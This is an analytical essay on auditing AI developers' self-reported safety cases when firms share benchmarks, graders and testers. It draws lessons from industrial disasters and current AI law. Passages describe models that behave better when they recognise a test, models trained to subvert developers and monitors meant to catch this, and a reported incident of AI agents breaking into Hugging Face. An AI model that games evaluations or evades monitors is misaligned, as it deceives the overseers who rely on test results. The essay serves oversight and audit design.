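# Third-party audit of self-reported AI safety cases that share evaluation tools and data

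## Safety cases and the evaluation inputs that firms share

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted the method. The firm that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, so it is self-reported, and a regulator or public institute (the oversight body) has to decide how far to rely on it.

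Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases about their own models. Much of the evidence in these cases comes from safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its safeguards stop it from doing. Several developers may use the same test questions, software or outside testers. When they do, an auditor has to examine the shared tools as well as the results each firm reports.

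### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice serious help towards making a biological weapon. Its evidence is that the model scored below a threshold, chosen by the developer, on a benchmark of practical laboratory problems (a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme). To support the claim with this score, the developer must argue that laboratory problems are what hold novices back, that the benchmark covers the problems that matter, that a model below the threshold solves too few of them to make a difference, and that the model showed its full ability in the test.

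Any of those steps can be false even if the score is accurate. For example, novices might fail at buying materials rather than at lab work, and the model might be good at advising on purchases. Safety engineers call this a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it.

Goal Structuring Notation is a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams that keep claims, arguments and evidence visibly separate. Broad claims branch into narrower ones, and each branch ends in evidence, which may be only a reference to data or results. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. They also show how easily an author can leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. In one published framework for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack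 rests directly on evidence. An auditor of such a case could confirm the test result but would find no stated reason why it supports the claim.

### The chain behind one score

The score in the biological example depends on a series of choices. The table lists them in order, with invented details, and shows roughly where each one comes from. Practice varies between firms and tests.

| Link | In the example | Who supplies it |
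|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who could do harm, and how | A novice with a basic laboratory and access to the model | The firm, often within risk categories set by law |
| Threshold: the result that would count as dangerous | 60% correct, about the level of a trained biologist | The firm, sometimes using a published human score |
| Test questions | 200 laboratory problems | Often an outside benchmark |
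| Harness: the software that runs the test, with its prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules | Web search and ten minutes per problem | The firm or an outside supplier |
| Elicitation: the effort to get the model to show its full ability | Repeated attempts, with refusals trained away | The firm or a testing company |
| Grader: the program, person or AI model that marks the answers | An AI model compares each answer with a reference answer | Often outside, sometimes another developer's model |
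| Statistics | An average with a margin of error | The firm, using standard formulas |
| Conclusion | 48% correct, so the claim stands | The firm |

Even the parts of a safety case that a firm writes itself can rely on material shared across the industry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its "catastrophic" risks from California's frontier AI statute and its "systemic" risks from the EU AI Act. Another developer under the same laws would start from the same categories, and if those categories omit a danger, both firms may fail to test for it.

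Thresholds are more specific to each firm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A firm can also revise such a framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its rules. An auditor who compares two cases from one firm therefore has to check whether the threshold changed between them.

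Elicitation is harder to inspect, because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers failed to bring out its full ability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track evaluation awareness and to set limits beyond which a training run may not proceed.

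Suppose the grader in the example rejects one correct answer in five because the wording differs from the reference answer. The model solved 120 of the 200 problems, or 60%, which reaches the threshold, but the grader accepts only 96 of them, so the developer reports 48%. The usual margin of error for 200 questions is about seven points either way, so the developer can state in good faith that the score lies between 41% and 55%. That margin accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for a grader that errs in one direction. Adding another thousand questions would narrow the margin without correcting the grader's error.

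If four other developers use the same grader on the same questions, each will report roughly four-fifths of its model's true score. The oversight body then receives five cases that each put a model below the threshold. These cases amount to one piece of evidence, even though their agreement looks like confirmation, because all five firms used the same faulty test. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent items fail for one shared reason.

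A shared input is any benchmark, dataset, model, software, testing firm or assumption that the safety cases of two or more firms rely on. Models are easy to overlook because a developer may use one to write training data or grade answers without naming it beside the final score. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI wants training systems to make every later use of a misaligned model traceable, including its use as a grader, so that staff can undo the effects. One company can do this for its own uses by keeping good records, but if other companies also use the model, somebody has to trace it across all of them.

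Auditors can also introduce a shared input by using AI agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers investigating the incident had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. If an auditor's agents run on a model that also graded the original tests, the audit could repeat the errors it was meant to find.

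### Why firms use the same inputs

Firms share benchmarks largely because new ones are expensive to build. Useful questions about dangerous biology have to come from people who have done the laboratory work, and those people are scarce. They must write the questions, check each other's answers and keep the set out of public view. A firm that adopts a finished benchmark avoids most of that work. A firm that reports a low score on its own test may also be suspected of designing the test to produce that result. Regulators and customers want to compare models, which is hard if every firm uses a different test.

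Developers are now asking for common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports OpenAI's argument that such standards would let firms keep building more capable models without penalising those that take more precautions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. If that body recommends particular tests, safety cases will probably overlap more.

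Shared evaluations make an overseer's work easier. One careful check of a common benchmark serves every safety case that relies on it, staff need to learn only one set of tools, and differences between two firms' scores are easier to interpret. But a fault in a shared test affects every case that uses it. A popular benchmark is also more likely to end up in training data, which is called contamination. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination pushes scores up, which errs on the side of caution, but on a test of good behaviour it can make an unsafe model look safe.

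Firms that report the same measure may calculate it with different tools. OpenAI has proposed limits on model capability that would rest on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom, drawing on a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' values are hard to compare. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. An overseer who received perplexity figures from five firms on this basis would struggle to compare them, which would defeat much of the purpose of sharing a measure.

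The overseer would still run the risk of a shared error. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so if all five firms relied on it heavily, they could all understate their models' abilities.

### Who checks, and what they check

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs contain a fairly demanding form of first-party checking, in which a firm checks its own safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A good dissenter may well catch a weak argument, but is less likely to catch a fault in an outside benchmark, because the dissenter sees only one company's results and probably has the same reasons as the training team to trust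 the test.

In contracted checking, a third party assesses a firm on terms the firm has agreed to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mother Jones found that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing team and chooses which employees they may interview. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's earlier principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

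The contracts give the assessors some protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. They let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI defends the programme by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These investigations are useful, but their scope depends on the consent of the company being investigated.

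In regulator-appointed checking, the oversight body either chooses an auditor, who reports to it, or does the work with its own staff. How much the auditor can see depends on legal powers. This arrangement is particularly useful for shared inputs because an auditor working for the oversight body can compare several firms' safety cases, whereas one hired by a single developer can ordinarily see only that developer's files.

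A safety case needs two kinds of audit, whoever does them. An input audit checks whether the tools, data and assumptions behind an evaluation are sound, while an output audit checks whether the reported results are true and support the conclusion. In the biological example, an output auditor who reran the test with the same grader would get 48% again and might well pass the case. An input auditor who marked fifty answers by hand would soon notice correct answers that the grader had rejected. But the input auditor could approve the questions and the grader without learning that the developer had barely tried to elicit the model's abilities, or had run the test on an older version of the model.

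OpenAI's November contracts include work resembling both input and output audits. Transluce's work is close to an input audit, since it will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will do something closer to an output audit by assessing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

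### How far developers use safety cases

Safety cases are a recent idea in AI development. In 2023 METR, which tests AI models, introduced the frontier safety policy, in which a developer sets out in advance how it will keep risks acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Unlike a policy, which states what a firm intends to do, a safety case has to show that a particular system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases in both self-regulation and government regulation. Anthropic published sketches of safety case arguments the same year and warned that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

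By late 2026, OpenAI was the clearest example of a developer trying to use safety cases in practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment. In November, OpenAI's own account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Feakins and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google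 DeepMind also provide for safety cases, though this is stronger evidence that the two companies intend to use them than that they already do.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that much of the work on AI safety cases deserves the name. In established practice, they argue, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until the system goes out of service. The engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk. The AI literature has mostly concentrated on deployment, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft, by comparison, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. Researchers justified safety cases for AI by pointing to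 their use in other industries. If they leave out the techniques of those industries, that justification no longer holds, and the result may be "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

The criticism seems largely right about the literature it surveys, though it dates from March 2026, and OpenAI's September guidelines have since moved some of the attention back to training. It is less clear how much of the older method will transfer. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative techniques to work poorly on systems this uncertain. Their worked example, which covers deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, takes its evidence from published research. It shows what a fuller case would look like, but not whether any one developer could supply the evidence. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism they discuss,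 would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence than on writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Their argument implies, though they do not say so, that a fault in a shared test could weaken several firms' safety cases at once. A case that rests on tests at the point of deployment is only as good as those tests, and tests are what firms are most likely to have in common. Records of how a developer filtered its training data, responded to warnings or changed a design come from that developer's own work, so a fault in a common benchmark would not corrupt every firm's records at once. These records can still be incomplete or flattering, and an auditor would have to check them too.

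## The record of self-assessed risk in other high-hazard industries

Oil companies, aircraft makers and car manufacturers assessed the risks of their own products long before AI developers did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that the results in other industries justify outsiders' distrust of companies that assess themselves. But in the Piper Alpha, Nimrod, Boeing, Gulf of Mexico and Volkswagen cases, someone else also had a duty to check, and much of what went wrong depended on what that checker could see or bothered to read.

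### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

Offshore regulation at the time consisted largely of detailed rules. A certifying authority inspected each installation against published guidance, and the Department of Energy sent its own inspectors. The department was also responsible for developing Britain's oil and gas, a conflict of interest that officials had recognised by the late 1970s. One of its inspectors visited Piper Alpha only weeks before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the visit too superficial to be much use as a safety test. The inspector had not discovered that the platform's work permit system,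 which should have told the night shift about the missing valve, was failing in practice.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991, and regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for each installation. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that its management system can keep them at that level. It may not operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case, and it must review the case at least every five years.

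Since 1996 operators have also needed a scheme of independent verification. The operator lists the equipment on which safety depends, such as fire pumps and shutdown valves, and pays competent people who are not responsible for that equipment to check that it is suitable and stays in good repair. Verification covers whether the valve described in the safety case actually closes, which the regulator cannot learn from a document.

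### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched a hot surface in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

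Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the official review's account of how the Nimrod's safety case was developed. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work was the best opportunity to find design flaws that had been in the aircraft for years. In November 2004, during this work, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which according to the review should have been a "wake up call".

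Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes his findings that the safety case missed the key dangers, that BAE bore substantial responsibility, and that QinetiQ shared responsibility. BAE left many hazards unresolved when it handed over its work, and QinetiQ endorsed that work without properly reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft must be safe after some 30 years of service, so they treated the exercise as documentation. Three organisations signed off on the process, but the second and third added little to the first's work.

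In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including a new independent airworthiness authority, which began work in April 2010. Ministers accepted 62 recommendations in full and 18 in principle (UK MAA, 2014). They declined to rename safety cases "risk cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, Haddon-Cave had wanted these cases to be short, proportionate and "home-grown". A firm is less able to treat a home-grown case as somebody else's paperwork, but being home-grown does not by itself give an outside adviser a reason to read it.

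### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to a manufacturer's staff. Boeing engineers with FAA authorisation checked whether parts of the 737 MAX met the rules, while the agency decided which checks to do itself. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

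In both crashes a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it within seconds. During development Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

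The FAA relied partly on Boeing's description of the system when deciding how much to delegate. An overseer that does this is likely to look least closely at the risks the firm has underrated.

Congress responded in 2020 by keeping delegation but requiring closer supervision. Manufacturers must now disclose more safety-critical information, and the FAA approves the individual engineers who act on its behalf. The FAA must also examine assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. It had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped production. In September 2025 it agreed to let Boeing issue some certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

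### Five oil-spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico

The closest precedent for AI developers that share evaluation tools comes from oil companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, required these companies to prepare spill response plans. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. Congress then asked five companies for their plans. *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010), the transcript of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing on 15 June, records the committee's findings and the companies' replies.

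One consultancy, the Response Group, had written all five plans. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said they were 90% identical but did not explain how he had measured this. *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) compared the plans' passages on an uncontrolled blowout. BP and ExxonMobil each promised to activate the response plan and assemble technical experts, in sentences that differed only in the company's name. Chevron and ConocoPhillips used the same text. Shell supplied a separate plan for controlling a well, but it relied on methods that had already failed at Macondo.

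All five companies also had the same contractor for spill equipment and counted on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, stored in Kiln, Mississippi. ExxonMobil's plan named the Response Group, the firm that wrote the plan, as the company's main source of predictions of where oil would drift in a spill.

The table lists the size of spill each company claimed it could handle, alongside two errors the plans shared. The figures for ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips come from Courthouse News, and the rest come from the hearing.

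| Company | Claimed capacity, barrels a day | Lists walruses, which do not live in the Gulf | Lists a wildlife expert who died in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 250,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Chevron | Over 200,000 | Yes | No |
| Shell | Over 200,000 | No | No |
| ExxonMobil | 166,000 | Yes | Yes |
| ConocoPhillips | 40,000 | Yes | Yes |

The walruses listed in BP's spill plan attracted most of the ridicule, but that error would not have stopped anyone from collecting oil. Such mistakes are more useful as signs of copying, and the plan had plenty of them. *BP’s spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*, an Associated Press analysis carried by HeraldNet, found wrong telephone numbers for marine scientists and disconnected numbers for offices that deal with stranded animals. PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental matters, found that the web link for one equipment supplier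 led to a Japanese shopping site. The group concluded that no regulator had seriously read the plan. That seems likely, although a regulator might also have noticed the errors and let them pass.

The capacity figures were a more serious problem. BP claimed that it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, yet it could not contain a leak then estimated at up to 40,000. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the committee that the MMS and the Coast Guard required companies to calculate a worst case using the agencies' own methods. By his account, the figure described the size of a hypothetical spill, not how much oil anyone could collect.

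Tillerson still stood by ExxonMobil's statement that it could meet its commitments in a worst case. He explained that the permit did not guarantee that oil would stay off the shore, and that the plan committed the company to respond only "to the maximum extent practicable". Almost no spill could have proved that promise false, however bad the outcome. Under further questioning, he conceded that "we are not well equipped to deal with" large spills.

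All five plans also counted on the same equipment and dispersant. Each plan on its own showed that the company had help available, but two blowouts at once would have left the companies competing for it. Representative Mike Doyle told the hearing that the government's ocean agency had warned that the administration could not handle a second spill at the same time. A regulator that approved the plans one by one had no particular reason to check whether companies might need the same resources at once.

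According to Wolfarth, writing for the watchdog site PRWatch, the Interior Department had approved all five plans. Congress had requested them only the week before the hearing, so its staff found the duplication within days, through a comparison the department could have made at any time.

The regulator may also have been a source of the errors. Tillerson said that regulations prescribed much of the content, including the models used to project spills. He traced the walruses to broad studies of marine mammals, many of them in environmental statements that the MMS compiled. Chevron's chief executive, John Watson, also said that his company's plan followed MMS guidelines. This defence suited the companies, and PEER suspected that the author had reused material from Arctic plans. But if Tillerson was right, an error could pass from the regulator to the consultancy and on to the companies, and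 an official who checked the plans against the agency's own material would not have found it.

Some of the missing knowledge was available. Soraghan (2010) reported that the MMS had also approved other plans, apparently separate from the response plans, in which companies said that a deepwater spill would have no significant effects. Yet an environmental assessment for a Shell project had warned in 2000 that regaining control of a well might mean capping it on the seabed at great depth. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports two findings by the staff of the national commission on the spill. When the blowout came, BP had no tested way to stop it except the slow drilling of a relief well, and the MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's efforts.

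Tillerson thought the industry should have had a single unified plan, because any large spill would require the same boats and booms. Wolfarth, a critic of the companies, also saw nothing wrong in principle with similar plans for similar disasters. They have a point, since five sets of idle equipment would be wasteful, and one good plan would be easier to check and rehearse than five. The problem was that the regulator accepted five versions of one plan without establishing that it would work in deep water. The committee's evidence was also mostly about the response to a spill, not its likelihood. The heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell all said they would have designed the well differently, and the similarity of the response plans does not contradict them.

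Markey introduced a bill to force companies to update their plans. His office announced it ten days after the hearing in *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses* (2010). The government replaced the MMS, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) eventually took over the plans. It budgeted for eight more posts in oil-spill work in 2012. BSEE's *Oil Spill Response Plans* describes a review in which staff verify that details are correct and current and that the plan as a whole shows the operator is prepared. *BSEE Has Opportunities To Help Industry Improve Oil Spill Preparedness* (2018), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the bureau was fulfilling its duty to help the industry prepare but could improve. A follow-up in 2022 found progress on the corrections.

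Exercises have since exposed faults that a reader of the plan could not have found. POGO's *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities* describes a drill in which important calls to the emergency team went to voicemail. The plan would have failed at that point even if every number in it had been correct.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's regulators could repeat the standard laboratory test for exhaust emissions themselves, but the company defeated it with software that detected the test from signs such as the pattern of speeds and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and at reduced strength on the road.

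Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on the road with portable instruments on board, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted about 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A second Volkswagen also exceeded the limit by a wide margin, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. California's regulator pressed the company for an explanation, retested cars after a recall meant to fix them, and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017.

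Repeating the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars would have confirmed the false result every time. An AI model with evaluation awareness could create the same problem, though Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software on purpose and a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the firm. An audit today would therefore have to allow for the possibility that a firm, or its model, behaves better during the test than at other times.

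### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The British offshore record looks encouraging. No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha occurred in British waters in the three decades after it, and official counts of serious oil and gas leaks fell substantially from their 1990s levels.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to safety cases. Disasters are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence. If they happened once every 25 years on average, the chance of 30 years without one would still be about 30%. Leaks are more frequent, so they are a better measure, but other changes could also have reduced them. Operators had to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines from 1989, before the first safety cases. The industry also had a new regulator and was more attentive to safety after a recent catastrophe.

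A comparison with the United States, which did not require offshore safety cases, does not settle the matter either. At the 2010 hearing, Representative Joe Barton said that American offshore waters had gone 50 years without a major accident, though two colleagues there recalled the Santa Barbara disaster of 1969. The quiet period after 1969 was still long, and it had convinced many people that blowout preventers worked. The oil companies also told the committee that they applied broadly the same standards in the Gulf and the North Sea, and Shell said that it already used a safety-case approach with its contractors. If so, practice in the two regions differed less than their regulations suggest.

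Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. She argued that hardly anyone had tested whether they worked, and that support for them rested largely on opinion and anecdote. She also argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of this confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways in which a system could become unsafe.

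Leveson points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a better model. It combines specific technical requirements with objective evidence and frequent audits. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began, and has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. This before-and-after comparison is stronger than the offshore one because the earlier losses were frequent, but it still lacks a control group, and submarines improved in other ways over the same period.

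Defenders of safety cases generally accept that confirmation bias is a danger. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has argued that authors and reviewers should counter it by searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a related method in which confidence in a claim grows only as engineers eliminate specific defeaters. Defenders also regard Nimrod as a bad safety case that does not discredit good ones. Haddon-Cave seems to have agreed, since he wanted to keep safety cases but reform them.

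Leveson appears to be right about the evidence. Nobody has shown convincingly that requiring safety cases lowers accident rates, and the offshore figures are compatible with a large effect or a small one. The defenders have a good answer to the charge of bias, but it depends on somebody reading the safety case sceptically, which QinetiQ had been hired to do for the Nimrod. A written argument is better than an unexplained assurance because it gives a critic something definite to attack, provided that the critic has the time and the incentive.

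### Recurring failures and what outside review caught

Public inquiries follow disasters. When a regulator sends back a weak safety case and the operator corrects it, there is usually no inquiry and often no public record. Inquiries are therefore useful for learning how self-assessment fails, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

The most common failure was that checkers worked from material the firm had chosen or written. FAA engineers assessed a version of MCAS that Boeing had since changed, and the reviewers of the spill plans had documents that contained little about deepwater response. More documents would not necessarily have helped. QinetiQ had BAE's reports and did not read them properly, and 500 pages on oil spills probably discouraged readers. Most of these failures resulted from optimism, haste and a belief that somebody else had checked. Outright fraud,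 as at Volkswagen and at some contract laboratories that falsified chemical safety data, was the exception.

A second failure was accepting claims that no observation could have contradicted. One example is a promise to respond as far as practicable. The belief that an old aircraft must be safe came close to being another, since each uneventful flight seemed to support it until the fire. An AI developer's claim that its safeguards are "appropriate" would have the same defect unless the developer also stated what result would show that they were inadequate.

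Most of the outside reviews that found these faults came too late to prevent an accident. Cullen, Haddon-Cave and the 737 MAX investigators had legal authority or official backing and months or years to work, and they already knew something had gone wrong. Their methods would be hard to apply to every safety case before approval.

The two simplest checks took far fewer resources. Congressional staff compared five plans and found in about a week that they shared an author, contractors and errors. The West Virginia researchers tested three cars on a modest budget and had not set out to catch anyone. Neither group knew more about the industry it examined than the regulator did, but the staff looked at all the firms together and the researchers took a measurement that the manufacturer had not prepared for.

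## What current law lets an oversight body demand

An oversight body needs either the owner's consent or a legal power to obtain an unreleased AI model or a benchmark with secret questions. In December 2026, nearly all the legal powers over AI safety evidence apply to developers. They mostly do not cover the organisations that write the tests, run them or supply the grading model. Evidence was easier to get in the oil-spill and Volkswagen cases. Congressional staff could compare five oil-spill plans because the companies handed them over, and the researchers who tested Volkswagens needed only ordinary cars.

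The last two rows of the table describe a voluntary commitment and a bill, neither of which binds anyone.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What the developer must produce | Who checks | Direct reach to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary | Documents on request; under the Code, a risk framework and a report on each model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission may also evaluate | Only suppliers that are model providers themselves |
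| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and model reports; confidential risk summaries; incident reports | No outside check required | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; SB 813 duties due by January 2028 | Nothing new | Verification organisations and auditors, if a developer uses them | Those organisations and auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | An annual audit | Independent auditor | The audit duty falls on developers |
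| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports | A state office | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing for the government | An auditor hired by the company | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Risk plans, model information, incident reports | Licensed verification organisations, for the largest developers | Those organisations |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

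The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, describes how to do this. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show compliance in some other way.

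A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its risk management framework and, normally before a model goes on the market, a Safety and Security Model Report. This report is the closest thing in current law to a filed safety case, because the developer must use it to justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

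A larger sample is much more likely to include a grading error. In the earlier biological example, the grader wrongly rejected 24 of 200 answers. Five random samples would have about a 47% chance of including at least one of those answers, and twenty would have more than a 90% chance. An official would still need to see the grader's verdict beside each answer and know enough biology to recognise the mistake.

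The Code also calls for independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer may go without them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. To qualify, the developer must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and no known change likely to increase the risk. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

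The benchmark condition is the weak point because, if the reference model already answers nearly every question correctly, a much more capable successor can hardly score higher. Several developers using the same saturated benchmark could each conclude in good faith that they need no outside evaluator. The other two conditions might prevent this, but they depend on what each developer knows about its own model.

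OpenAI also uses the comparison when it considers, every six months, whether to revise the reports on its most capable models. It regards a revision as unnecessary if the model is similarly safe or safer. Under its framework, it "may" consult outside experts.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model, including its source code. It can require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would let the Commission rerun a developer's test with a different grader, which no American state can yet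 require.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, so outside researchers cannot use such requests to compare them across firms. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations.

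SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check the framework or the assessments. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. They kept the requirement that companies report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

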